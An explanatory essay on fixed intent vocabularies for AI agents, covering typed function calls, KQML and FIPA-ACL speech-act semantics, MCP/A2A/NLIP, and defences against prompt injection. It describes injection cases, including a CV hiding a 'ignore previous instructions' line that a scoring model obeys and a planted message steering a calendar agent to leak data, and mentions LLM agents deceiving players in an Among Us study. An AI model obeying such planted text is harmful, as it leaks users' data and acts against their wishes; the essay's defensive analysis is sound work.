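# Can a fixed vocabulary of permitted intents capture what users want AI agents to do?

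## What a fixed vocabulary of intents is

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, such as reading mail, changing a calendar or booking a train. It uses a large language model (LLM), a system that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Some designers let an agent act or communicate only through a fixed vocabulary, which is a finite list of action or message types set in advance. Ordinary software can then check each step before it takes effect, which is much harder when the agent may write any message or run any command. In such systems, an "intent" is a label for what a user or an agent wants done, such as "reschedule meeting". The label may not capture everything the person means, and people who build and study agents disagree about how often this happens and how much it matters.

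### One request, written as a typed call

Suppose someone tells an agent on a Monday: "Move Thursday's dentist appointment to next week, unless it clashes with Maya's recital, and apologise for the late notice." The agent's list has an action for changing appointments, `reschedule(event_id, new_time)`, and the agent fills it in:

`reschedule("dentist-thu", "Tuesday 15 December, 10:00")`

This is a typed call, a request to run one listed action with arguments that must match declared data types. Here `event_id` must name a calendar entry and `new_time` must be a date and time. A program can check both instantly, look up whether the slot is free, and ask the user to approve the change.

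The call leaves out most of the sentence, including the condition about the recital. A careful agent may have applied the condition by looking up the recital before it chose Tuesday, but the call doesn't record that. If the clinic answers that Tuesday is full and offers Wednesday at four, software that has only the call has no basis for refusing, even if Maya plays then. The condition was also ambiguous. "Unless it clashes" could mean "pick a time that doesn't clash" or "if it clashes, leave Thursday alone", and the call contains the agent's guess without showing that it was a guess.

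The apology is lost too, because `reschedule` has no place for it. The clinic's receptionist sees only a moved appointment. The preferences behind the request are lost as well. This person cares more about the recital than the dentist, would probably accept the week after next, and wants to stay on good terms with the clinic. None of this is in the request, but a human assistant would infer it and would need it if the plan went wrong.

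A designer can repair some of this by lengthening the list. A new action, `apologise(recipient, reason)`, would cover the apology to the clinic. Its `reason` could be an enum, a data type that allows only a few preset values, such as "late notice" or "missed appointment". An extra argument on `reschedule`, such as `avoid_event`, would specify the recital as an event to avoid. Each addition handles the request it was written for, but someone still has to foresee the next request. Adding a single argument called `note` that accepts any string is easier. This free-text field would hold the apology, the condition and the preference, but it would also remove much of what made the list easy to check.

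### Finite types, unlimited calls

A vocabulary is a finite set of action types, each with a data type for every argument it takes. The number of possible calls to an action is the product of the number of values each of its arguments can have, and the vocabulary permits the sum of these products over all its actions. With 40 calendar events, 200 open slots and the three actions `cancel(event_id)`, `confirm(event_id)` and `reschedule(event_id, new_time)`, the total is 40 + 40 + (40 × 200) = 8,080 calls, few enough for a tester to try them all.

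Adding a twenty-token note to `reschedule` leaves the list at three entries but multiplies the number of possible calls. Tokens are the word fragments an LLM reads and writes. If the model has 100,000 of them, each of the 8,000 rescheduling calls has 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, versions.

So a fixed set of types still allows an unlimited number of possible calls if even one type has a free-text field. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of the language model Llama 3.2 play 1,100 text-based games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to eliminate the other players without detection. The agents chose their moves from a menu that let them go to an adjacent room, complete a task or, for impostors, kill. During meetings the only option was SPEAK, which the agents used to produce more than a million tokens of dialogue. The impostors'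 deception, which was mostly vagueness and hedging with few outright lies, all took place through this one permitted action, so a check on action types alone would have recorded it only as SPEAK.

How much a vocabulary restricts an agent depends far more on the least restricted input it accepts than on its number of entries. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, includes a tool named `code_exec` that accepts any Python program. A vocabulary containing only that tool would still permit whatever Python can do on the machine. The guide's `timestamp` tool is much more restrictive, because its input must match a pattern for a month, day, year and hour.

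### Where the list can sit

A designer can put a fixed vocabulary of intents between the user and the agent. A clinic's booking assistant might offer "book", "move" and "cancel", and assign each patient's message to one of the three before doing anything else. If the assistant chooses the wrong one, the patient is there to see the mistake and can rephrase.

In the dentist example, the list sits further along, between the agent and its tools. The user speaks freely, and the agent turns the request into tool calls. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025), the developer usually describes each tool in ordinary language, and the model infers from the description when to use the tool and with what arguments. A common standard called the Model Context Protocol lets a server publish a list of its tools for agents to discover. An agent may therefore find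 new actions while it works, though someone has still declared each one beforehand. If part of the request is lost when the agent turns it into calls, the user won't see the loss unless the system shows the call and asks for approval.

Agents can also use the list to communicate with each other. If the clinic has its own agent, it and the patient's agent may share a set of message types, as agents did under the older standards KQML and FIPA-ACL, or they may write to each other in English. Bădică and colleagues say that plain language can convey nuance that a formal message cannot encode, but warn that it leaves more room for misreading and for hidden malicious content.

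An argument about one of these positions may not hold for the others. For example, a user can talk without restriction to an agent that has only three tools and no way to send a message.

### Speech acts

The theory behind much of this comes from philosophy. In his 1955 Harvard lectures, published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin argued that people act by speaking, as when they promise, warn, resign or apologise. Philosophers call these speech acts, and they distinguish an utterance's content from its force, which is the act the speaker performs with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which may be a prediction, a command or a threat.

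Austin tentatively sorted speech acts into five categories. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), the American philosopher John Searle found the sorting unsystematic and proposed five classes of his own, based mainly on the purpose of the act. Representatives commit the speaker to something being true ("the appointment is on Thursday"). Directives try to get the hearer to do something ("move it"). Commissives commit the speaker to a future action ("I'll be there on Tuesday"). Expressives convey a feeling or attitude about something ("sorry for the late notice"). Declarations make a change by announcing it, as when a clinic with the authority to cancel an appointment writes "your appointment is cancelled".

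Anyone who wants to write a list of intents should be encouraged by Searle's conclusion that people do rather few basic things with language. He was arguing against a common reading of Wittgenstein, on which language has indefinitely many uses. But Searle wrote a speech act as F(p), a force F applied to a content p, and he classified only F, leaving the content as open as language itself. His five classes are also broad. An order and a plea are both directives, and he counted at least twelve dimensions along which one act can differ from another. When Milkowski and Weninger sorted their agents' meeting talk into these classes, nearly every utterance was a directive and none was a declaration, so the labels distinguished very little in that material.

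Searle added that people often do several of these things in one utterance. In the dentist request, the user directs the agent to pass on an apology to the clinic, so the directive contains an expressive. Expressives fit badly into a list of actions. On Searle's account, an assertion has to match the world and a request aims to make the world match the words. An apology does neither, because it takes for granted that the thing being apologized for happened. Tools for looking things up and for changing things therefore have no obvious place for it.

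Speakers also leave the force unstated. "Can you pass the salt?" is a question in form but normally a request, and "Thursday's no good for the dentist any more" could be a request to reschedule or just a complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the force depends on what the speaker intends and whether the audience can recognize that intention. A person or system therefore has to guess the intent before labeling it, even when the labels are perfectly precise.

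### How function calling works

Today developers mostly put a vocabulary between a model and its tools by means of function calling. The developer first writes a schema, the machine-readable declaration of a typed call's name, arguments and allowed values. It is usually in JSON, a common text format for structured data. For the dentist example it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "reschedule",
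  "description": "Move a calendar event to a new time.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": {"type": "string", "enum": ["dentist-thu", "maya-recital"]},
      "new_time": {"type": "string", "format": "date-time"}
    },
    "required": ["event_id", "new_time"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The application sends this schema to the model along with the user's words. Schemas take up room in the model's input and cost money, and OpenAI finds that models choose more accurately from a small set. It suggests a soft limit of fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, with a search tool to load others as needed. Developers therefore have reasons unrelated to safety to keep their lists short.

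The model then writes either an ordinary reply or one or more structured calls, each consisting of a function name and a set of arguments. The calendar has not changed yet, because the model has only written text.

Next, the application's own code checks that the function in the call exists and that the arguments have the right types. A designer can add any other rule that a program can evaluate, such as that the event must belong to this user or that the new time must fall within the clinic's opening hours. A typed list makes this step possible because a program can test a date against opening hours far more reliably than it can check a paragraph of prose.

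If the call passes, the application runs the action and sends the result back to the model, which either makes another call or tells the user what it did.

The schema sets `additionalProperties` to false, which OpenAI requires in its strict mode. This deliberate restriction stops the model from adding any argument that the developer did not declare, so the call cannot include the apology. OpenAI advises developers to use enums and structure to "make invalid states unrepresentable", and gives the example of a light switch with separate `on` and `off` arguments, which would let a call ask for both. The advice is sound, but the same technique also makes some reasonable requests impossible to express.

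### What constrained decoding guarantees

Without constraints, a model can write a malformed call, such as one with a missing bracket or a function name that does not exist. Strict mode prevents this by constrained decoding. An LLM writes one token at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over all possible tokens. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes how a separate program checks, at every step, whether the text so far plus each token could still be the beginning of a valid call. Tokens that fail get probability zero, and the model picks from the rest.

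The set of valid tokens changes as the text grows. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a JSON object with one field, `value`. An opening brace is valid at the start but not after `{"val`. OpenAI's software converts the schema into a grammar in advance so that it can check tokens quickly. On the company's own test of complicated schemas, an earlier GPT-4 model scored below 40%. Training alone got its new 2024 model to 93%, and constrained decoding brought it to 100%, so malformed calls now have a known engineering solution.

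The guarantee covers only the form of the output. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) says that it limits what the model can emit but doesn't determine what the model prefers or whether the output means the right thing. Under the schema above, a call that moves Maya's recital to make room for the dentist is valid.

The same paper proposes a measure of how much freedom a constraint leaves: the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the constraint admits at each step, summed over the whole output. Text that the schema fixes completely scores zero. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, unconstrained text scores close to 16.6 bits per token, so a twenty-token note adds about 330 bits. Picking one of the 8,000 rescheduling calls from earlier takes about 13 bits.

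Restricting a model to a fixed list can also cause errors when none of the listed actions fits. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) limited small models to an enum of valid tool names plus a few special options such as "None". On a benchmark where format errors were common, one model's accuracy in choosing tools rose from 49.5% to 78.1%. On the reliability part of another benchmark, a smaller model's score fell from 83.6% to 60.9%. The paper suggests that the enum probably nudged the model into naming a tool even when no tool was appropriate, although "None" was on the list. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) treats declining as half of the job for a model that routes requests to tools, since a model that always calls a tool will send a legal question to a weather service. These results come from small models, and larger ones may well decline more reliably. Still, a request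 that the list does not cover may lead to a well-formed call to the wrong action, which is harder to notice than an error message.

### Prompt injection

Much of the current interest in fixed vocabularies comes from security concerns such as prompt injection, in which text planted in material an agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model does so.

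The title's comparison is with an older attack on databases, in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can stop that attack because a database has separate channels for commands and data. An LLM instead receives the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix this problem, and advises designers to rely on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. Half a year later, Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported from a London trade conference that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit for software security, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

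A fixed vocabulary is the kind of safeguard David C recommends. A message that claims to be from the clinic might contain hidden text telling the agent to forward the user's calendar to a stranger. An agent that can only cancel, confirm and reschedule can't do that, even if the text persuades it to try. It could still cancel the appointment, which would be a nuisance. But if `reschedule` has a `note` field that goes to whoever sent the message, the attacker can tell the agent to put the calendar in the note, and the call will pass every format check.

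### Where the views divide

Some designers want one standard set of message types for all agents. Others want a short list of approved actions for each application. Critics reply that intentions do not come in preset categories. Another group would keep the listed actions but let the agent combine them in short programs. Much of the disagreement depends on four things that people can measure, at least roughly.

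Coverage is the share of real requests that a vocabulary can express without losing something the user cares about. The dentist sentence is a failure of coverage for `reschedule`, but it is invented, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. To measure how much a vocabulary reduces task completion, researchers usually compare the utility of agents with and without it. Utility is the share of tasks an agent completes correctly when it is not under attack. The harm a vocabulary prevents is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's aim.

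People may not keep to the list. For example, a user who finds no field for an apology may well rename the calendar entry "Dentist (sorry about the short notice)", and the clinic will get the message through a field meant for titles.

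## One standard set of message types for all agents

Some designers wanted a single list of message types for every agent, whoever built it and whatever its job. Researchers call such a list, with the rules for using it, an agent communication language (ACL). One of the two best known is KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which came out of a research programme funded by American government agencies in the early 1990s. Finin, Weber and colleagues (1993) circulated an early draft, *Specification of the KQML Agent-Communication Language*. The other is FIPA-ACL, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities. Its December 2002 standard lists 22 message types and defines them in formal logic (FIPA, 2002).

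In both languages, a message starts with a performative, a label for the speech act the message performs, such as asking, telling or requesting. The subject matter goes in a separate field. The list of performatives therefore names what one agent may be doing when it writes to another, not everything people might want. In Searle's notation F(p), the list specifies the options for F and leaves the content p open.

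### The case for a universal list

Suppose the dental patient's agent sends the clinic's agent "Tuesday, 10:00". This could be a question about whether the slot is free, a request to book it, an acceptance of an earlier offer or a statement of when the patient will arrive. If one company wrote both agents, its programmers can agree on a convention. Companies that have never been in contact can't, and with thousands of agents, nobody could negotiate a convention for every pair. If all agents label their messages with types from a shared list, the recipient can tell which meaning is intended without a separate agreement.

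Finin, Labrou and Mayfield (1995) began *KQML as an agent communication language* with how people communicate. Two speakers need a common language, and they need to mean the same thing by its terms. A physicist and a car enthusiast may mean different things by "velocity". Speakers also rely on a shared etiquette for asking and requesting, parts of which recur across human languages. KQML handles language, meaning and etiquette in separate parts of the message, so that changing one doesn't affect the others. Extending it to dentistry, for example, would require a new vocabulary of dental terms but no change to "ask" and "tell".

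A common standard also saves work. If n systems each store facts in their own language, translating directly between every pair takes n(n − 1) translators, one for each direction. With a common intermediate language, each system needs only one translator in and one out, or 2n in total. For ten systems, that is 20 translators instead of 90. The calculation concerned KIF, a companion language for expressing facts, but the same reasoning applies to a common set of performatives.

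KQML also has performatives that help agents find each other. The clinic's agent can announce which messages it will handle by sending `advertise` to a facilitator, an agent that keeps a register of services. The patient's agent, which doesn't know about the clinic, sends the facilitator `recruit` with its question inside. The facilitator forwards the question to the clinic's agent, which replies directly to the patient's agent. The facilitator can make the match from the performative and the fields that describe the content, even if it can't read the content.

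The designers knew that the length of the list was a compromise. With very few performatives, agents have to put the purpose of a message into its content, where other agents may not understand it. In a long list, some performatives overlap or differ only slightly. The designers settled on about two dozen, and an agent needed to handle only the one or two relevant to its work. A community could add more if its members agreed on what they meant, but anyone who used a reserved performative had to use it in the standard way.

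### Inside a KQML message

A question from the patient's agent might look like this:

```
(ask-one
  :sender      patient-agent
  :receiver    clinic-agent
  :reply-with  q1
  :language    Prolog
  :ontology    clinic-appointments
  :content     "free(dentist, Day, Time)")
```

The agent uses the performative `ask-one` to request a single answer. With `ask-all` it would get every free slot in one reply, and with `stream-all` it would get them one at a time. The sender and receiver fields hold names, and `reply-with` gives the question an identifier that the clinic will quote in its answer.

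The content is written in Prolog, a logic programming language. The capitalised words are blanks for the clinic to fill. The receiver uses the `language` field to determine how to parse the content. The `ontology` field identifies the set of definitions for terms such as `free` and `dentist`. Without it, one agent might take "free" to mean that a slot is available and the other that the visit costs nothing.

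If the clinic has a slot, its agent sends back a `tell` with the content `free(dentist, tuesday, 10)`. KQML software ignores the content except to find where it ends, so the same software can carry a stock price or a medical record. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) describes this independence of message and content as one of the language's main contributions.

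The designers needed a common model of a program so that "ask" and "tell" would have the same meaning for every program. They modelled each agent as having two virtual knowledge bases, one for its beliefs and one for its goals. The clinic's agent may be a database with a web page in front of it, but other agents can treat it as believing that Tuesday at ten is free. An `ask-one` message then queries its beliefs, and a `tell` message reports from them. The model also fits mail servers and simulations, so an old program could join in once someone had written an interface for it.

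At first the designers described the performatives only in English. In 1995 they still called KQML's semantics an open issue, and critics saw this as a serious gap. If programmers at two companies read the description of `tell` differently, their agents will use the same label for different things.

### FIPA's 22 acts

FIPA set out to close this gap with logic. It based its language on Arcol, which France Télécom had developed for a system in which a computer converses with a person. FIPA calls its performatives communicative acts, and they fall roughly into six groups:

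| Purpose | Acts |
|---|---|
| Stating facts | `inform`, `confirm`, `disconfirm`, `inform-if`, `inform-ref` |
| Asking for information | `query-if`, `query-ref`, `subscribe` |
| Asking for action | `request`, `request-when`, `request-whenever`, `cancel` |
| Negotiating | `cfp` (call for proposals), `propose`, `accept-proposal`, `reject-proposal` |
| Responding | `agree`, `refuse`, `failure`, `not-understood` |
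| Passing messages on | `proxy`, `propagate` |

Only `not-understood` is compulsory. An agent that uses any of the others must follow FIPA's definition.

The four primitive acts are `inform`, `confirm`, `disconfirm` and `request`, and FIPA builds the rest from these. A `query-if`, for example, is a `request` that the other agent inform the sender whether something is true. An `agree` is an `inform` that the sender intends to do what the other agent asked. A `cancel` is a `disconfirm` of an intention that the receiver thinks the sender still has.

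These acts can express more of the dentist request than `reschedule(event_id, new_time)` could. An `accept-proposal` can include a condition, so if the clinic offers any free slot next week, the patient's agent can accept provided that the slot doesn't fall on Wednesday afternoon. The agent can't mention Maya's recital unless the clinic's ontology includes recitals, but it can list the recital's hours as times to avoid. The apology is harder to express, because the agent could inform the clinic that the patient regrets the late notice, but that would report the patient's feelings rather than apologize.

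### What "inform" means

FIPA defines each act by its feasibility preconditions (FP), which must hold before an agent may send the message, and its rational effect (RE), which is what a sender can hope to achieve. For `inform` the definition is:

⟨i, inform(j, φ)⟩

FP: B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)

RE: B_j φ

Here i is the sender, j is the receiver and φ is the proposition in the message, such as "Tuesday at ten is free". The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", and B_i φ means that i believes φ. Bif_j φ is short for B_j φ ∨ B_j ¬φ, so it means that j believes either φ or its negation. U_j φ means that j is uncertain about φ but thinks it more likely true than false, and Uif_j φ means that either U_j φ or U_j ¬φ holds.

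In words, the sender must believe φ and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. The message is meant to make the receiver believe φ.

The formula requires only that the sender does not believe the receiver has a view, written ¬B_i(…). An agent that knows nothing about the receiver therefore satisfies it. A stricter rule would require the sender to believe that the receiver has no view, written B_i ¬(…). FIPA points out that the sender doesn't have to find out what the receiver knows, which makes its rule milder than Arcol's.

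The second condition also distinguishes the assertive acts from one another. If the clinic's agent thinks the patient's agent has no view about the Tuesday slot, it uses `inform`. If it thinks the patient's agent already suspects that the slot is free, it uses `confirm`. If the patient's agent wrongly believes that the slot is taken, the clinic's agent sends `disconfirm` with the content "Tuesday at ten is taken".

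Similarly, the sender of a `request` must believe that the receiver is the one who would perform the action and hasn't already adopted it as a lasting goal. The intended effect is that the action gets done.

Neither effect is guaranteed. A receiver that gets an `inform` may conclude that the sender believes φ and wants the receiver to believe it. Whether the receiver believes φ depends on how much it trusts the sender.

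KQML eventually acquired formal definitions as well, but they differed from those of the other language. In *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, Labrou and Finin define `tell` so that the sender must know that the receiver wants the information. An agent therefore can't use it to volunteer information, so they suggest a further performative, `proactive-tell`. A `tell` also succeeds once the receiver knows that the sender believes φ, while an `inform` is meant to make the receiver believe φ. Messages in the two languages look almost identical, but exact translation between them is in general impossible.

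### The trouble with private beliefs

A standard for agents that don't know each other is of little use if nobody can tell which agents violate it. Singh argues in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that rules about beliefs and intentions have this problem, because an outsider can't check them without seeing inside the agent. Even complete access wouldn't be enough, since no accepted theory uniquely determines a program's beliefs from its design. For example, two programs might both store "Tuesday at ten is free" in a variable called `beliefs`, but one of them might never use that variable. If the programmer's description settles what an agent believes, then any agent counts as compliant if its documentation says it is.

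The rules can also forbid ordinary messages. In one of his examples, two negotiating agents have reached a price of $5, and one wants to close with "Okay, so the price is $5". The speaker believes that the price is $5, so it meets the first condition for `inform`. But it also believes that the other agent believes this, which makes B_i(Bif_j φ) true and violates the second condition. FIPA's milder rule doesn't help, because here the sender does know what the receiver thinks.

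The agent can't switch to a different label either. `confirm` requires it to think that the other side is uncertain, and `disconfirm` requires it to believe that the price is something else. The agent could have used `accept-proposal` when it first took the offer, but the same condition prevents it from repeating the result for the record. People often repeat the terms at the end of a deal, precisely because both sides already know them.

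FIPA's first condition requires sincerity, which causes a separate problem in negotiations. A buyer's agent may keep its maximum price secret but must not bluff about it. FIPA acknowledged in a footnote that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, and left those cases outside the standard. Sincerity is a much less reasonable assumption for two companies' agents arguing over money than it was for Arcol, whose computer existed to help the person it was talking to.

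The criticism also covers the choice of acts on the list. Singh's classification has seven categories: assertives, directives, commissives, permissives, prohibitives, declaratives and expressives. This is close to Searle's five classes, with permitting and forbidding added. All the primitives in KQML and Arcol are assertives or directives, so they cover two of the seven categories.

FIPA formally defines `agree` as a report of an intention, although the name suggests a commissive. Suppose the clinic's agent agrees to hold a slot on Tuesday at ten and then gives it to someone else. Under FIPA's definition, the agent never made a promise, so at worst it misreported its intention.

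### Wooldridge's verification problem

Michael Wooldridge's *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999) treats compliance as a problem of program verification, the branch of computer science that proves that software meets its specification. The problem is to determine, given a program and a language with a formal semantics, whether the program respects that semantics whenever it communicates. Checking the form of its messages is trivial. Checking their meaning should in principle be an ordinary verification task, because "the sender believes φ" is a condition that the program must satisfy. But nobody knew how to attribute FIPA's kind of mental state to an arbitrary program, so the condition could not be checked.

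His solution is to replace belief with knowledge defined only by the states of programs. A global state records each program's position in its code and the contents of its memory. Two global states are indistinguishable to agent i if i's own position and memory are the same in both. Agent i knows φ if φ is true in every state that i cannot distinguish from the current one. In his language, an agent may inform another of φ only if it knows φ in this sense.

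Suppose the clinic's agent keeps a variable that records whether Tuesday at ten is free, and every booking goes through the agent, which updates the variable at once. Whenever the variable is set to "free", the slot is free, so the agent knows this and may send an `inform`. If the receptionist also writes bookings in a paper diary, the variable can be set to "free" when the slot is taken. The agent then no longer knows that the slot is free, even when it is, and sending an `inform` would break the rule.

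This makes compliance a mathematical question, but the rule is harder to satisfy where people also use paper diaries, because knowledge of this kind, unlike FIPA's beliefs, can't be mistaken. The proof also requires a model of the programs, which a clinic's software supplier is unlikely to give a competitor. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages*, counts a semantics as verifiable only if an independent observer could determine whether agents conform to it. A method that needs the source code meets this standard only if the observer can get the code.

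Labrou and Finin, who had worked on KQML's semantics for years, describe how little the logic affected working systems. The formal definitions used logics that often can't be implemented efficiently and sometimes can't be computed at all. Programmers followed their own intuitive understanding of each label. "Using KQML" came to mean that a system could parse its messages and put them in a queue. Small differences in even these conventions often stopped systems with the same ACL from working together.

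### Commitments in place of beliefs

Singh instead defines a message by what it publicly commits someone to. Raising a hand in an auction counts as a bid, and clicking "submit" in an online shop authorises a charge, whatever the person intended. He writes C(x, y, G, p) for a commitment by agent x to agent y that p, within a group G whose rules both have accepted. For the dentist, G might be a booking platform.

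Leaving out G, the core meanings of six acts from x to y are:

| Act | Commitment | In words |
|---|---|---|
| `inform` | C(x, y, p) | x is answerable for p being true |
| `promise` | C(x, y, RFp) | x will see that p comes about |
| `request` | C(y, x, RFp) | y is to see that p comes about |
| `permit` | C(x, y, EFp) | x accepts that p may come about |
| `forbid` | C(y, x, ¬RFp) | y is to see that p doesn't come about |
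| `declare` | C(x, y, p) | x is answerable for p, which its own declaration brings about |

F means "eventually", R means "in the course that events actually take", and E means "in at least one possible course of events".

If the clinic's agent promises to hold the Tuesday ten o'clock appointment until noon, the platform can record the commitment. If someone else gets the slot at eleven, anyone with access to the messages and bookings can see the breach without inspecting either agent's program. The closing message about the $5 price is also no longer a problem, because an agent can commit itself to a statement that the other side already accepts.

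According to Singh, a `request` binds the clinic only if the clinic accepts it explicitly or has agreed beforehand to honour requests of that kind. Without this condition, the entry for `request` would seem to let anyone bind the clinic just by asking. A platform could require clinics to honour cancellations but leave them free to refuse new bookings. The meaning of a request therefore depends partly on the group's rules.

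Commitments make only some of a speaker's claims checkable. Singh uses the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that a speaker makes three claims at once: that the statement is true, that the speaker is sincere, and that the speaker is entitled to make it. An observer can test the first against the facts, and an authority in the group can rule on the third. Sincerity is still as hard to establish as it was for FIPA, so Singh keeps it as a commitment but doesn't rely on it between strangers.

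By 2011 much of the field had accepted this approach. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011), nine researchers, including Singh, disagreed about a good deal but agreed that any semantics for communication in open systems, where independent parties build the agents, must rest on social concepts rather than mental ones. They also agreed that the semantics of FIPA-ACL is not suitable for specifying protocols in such systems, and that commitment is an important concept for making communication precise.

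Several of the nine had spent their careers working on commitments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a survey of engineers would be. Their agreement also covers only open systems. A company that writes all its own agents can inspect them and make them sincere, so much of the compliance objection no longer applies.

They agreed less on what should replace FIPA's rules. Jones and Artikis doubted that commitment alone was enough. Dignum warned that flexible, meaning-based protocols take more computation, which some applications don't need. Chopra pointed out that messages can cross in transit, so a customer and a merchant see them in different orders, and the customer concludes that the merchant has committed to deliver while the merchant concludes that it has not. Bentahar proposed that protocols list what agents may not do, because there are far too many permitted possibilities to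 specify. Singh went furthest and advised researchers to give up on a general-purpose ACL and let each community set its own standards.

Chopra and colleagues also admitted that the field's influence had been "somewhat muted" and that its community had failed to grow much.

### What MCP, A2A and NLIP kept and dropped

The protocols developers now use to connect LLM-based agents kept much of the outer structure of KQML and FIPA-ACL but dropped the universal list of speech acts and the logic of belief. An LLM has no explicit list of beliefs that an inspector could compare with its messages, so FIPA's preconditions would be at least as hard to check today.

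The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a fixed set of operations, including listing a server's tools and calling a tool. Listing tools does much the same job as KQML's `advertise`. But a tool call may look up a price, cancel an appointment or send a promise to a customer, so "call a tool" is not a speech act in any useful sense. Each developer describes the purpose in the tool's name and description. Each tool also has its own schema, which partly replaces the shared ontology but doesn't define what the same words mean on another server.

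Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released in 2025, is closer in purpose to the older languages because it connects agents to other agents. Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills. Messages can contain text, files or structured data but have no performative, so the receiving agent again has to work out from context whether "Tuesday, 10:00" is a question or a booking.

A2A does have a short standard list of task states, such as working, completed, failed, rejected or waiting for more input. These partly overlap with FIPA's `agree`, `failure` and `refuse`. Both sides can see them, so they are closer to Singh's public record than to FIPA's private beliefs. But they aren't commitments, because "working", for example, doesn't specify what the agent owes the other side if it stops.

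The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), from the standards body Ecma International, relies most heavily on ordinary language. Its messages specify the format of their content, such as text or structured data, much as KQML's `language` field did, but they have no standard label for their purpose. KQML's designers wanted shared ontologies so that programs would not have to interpret each other's terms, whereas NLIP's designers expect an LLM at the receiving end to do so.

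One part of the older researchers' programme, the use of web technology, did prevail. Labrou and Finin had urged their colleagues to use the web's formats and security tools instead of building special infrastructure for agents. MCP and A2A both do this, sending JSON messages that can travel over ordinary web connections.

Bădică and colleagues' 2025 comparison of formal and plain-language messages applies to this change. With A2A or NLIP, the patient's agent can apologise to the clinic in ordinary text. No act on FIPA's list allowed it to do this properly. But an attacker can also put instructions for the clinic's agent in the same text.

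## A short list of approved actions

Some designers write a short list of actions for a single application, such as the clinic's `confirm`, `cancel` and `reschedule`. They worry less about a common language for all agents than about what an agent might do after planted text misleads it. They assume this will eventually happen, so they include only actions whose worst effects they know beforehand and can accept.

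### Why better models may not be enough

An alternative is to train models to ignore planted instructions, and developers have made progress with this. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced in July. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous version. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, resistance to planted instructions has improved again since then.

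This weakens the case for a closed list, but a low rate doesn't guarantee safety. If an attacker targeted 10,000 agents and the 2.0% rate held, about 200 would follow the planted instructions. Dongol (2026) points out in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that tests with known attacks can't show that every attack would fail, and attackers who adapted their methods have got past twelve recent defences.

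An attack's success rate also doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack does. A 2% risk may be tolerable if the result is a misplaced dental appointment, but not if it is a leaked inbox. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from this concern in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They require that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this requirement while both the agent and its defences rely on today's kind of language model, so they describe six designs for agents with narrower jobs.

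### The action-selector pattern

The action-selector pattern is the strictest of their designs. Their example is a customer-service chatbot that can take three actions: fetch a link to the customer's last order, direct the customer to the password settings, or direct the customer to the payment settings.

Suppose a customer writes, "My card has expired, where do I put the new one?" The model picks the third action, and ordinary software runs it and shows the customer the link. The model does nothing more, because the action's output goes to the customer and never back to the model. An action may also be a template with blanks, such as a database query in which the model fills in only the order number.

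An attacker can write instructions into a product review, a web page or an order record, but they can steer the model only if some action fetches them and returns them to it. In this pattern no action returns such text to the model, so the planted instructions can't steer it, even if it is easily misled.

A short list would not by itself prevent third parties from steering the agent. If an agent with the same three actions could also read their results, it could still follow instructions in an order record's note about which action to take next. Withholding the results prevents this, and the list limits the damage from anything that reaches the model some other way.

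The user's own message is one such way, because people paste text from websites and an attacker can trick someone into pasting a malicious prompt. The model might then pick the wrong action, though only from the list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest deleting the user's message before the system writes a reply, so that pasted text can't shape the answer. They also want a login check for actions such as returning an order. A call like `cancel_order(order_id)` is well formed whether the order belongs to the customer or to a stranger.

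The pattern works badly for the dentist request. The agent can't look up Maya's recital and then choose a time, because the model would have to read the result, and anyone who sends an invitation can put text in a calendar. The extra argument `avoid_event` would help only if ordinary code, not the model, compared the two times.

### Letting the model plan first

The plan-then-execute pattern is looser. The model lists every call it will make before it reads any untrusted data. It may then see the results of those calls, but they can't change which calls the agent makes.

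For the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the plan has two steps:

```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The model fills the blank after reading the calendar, so an invitation with hidden instructions can change the text that John Doe receives, but it can't add a third call or change the recipient.

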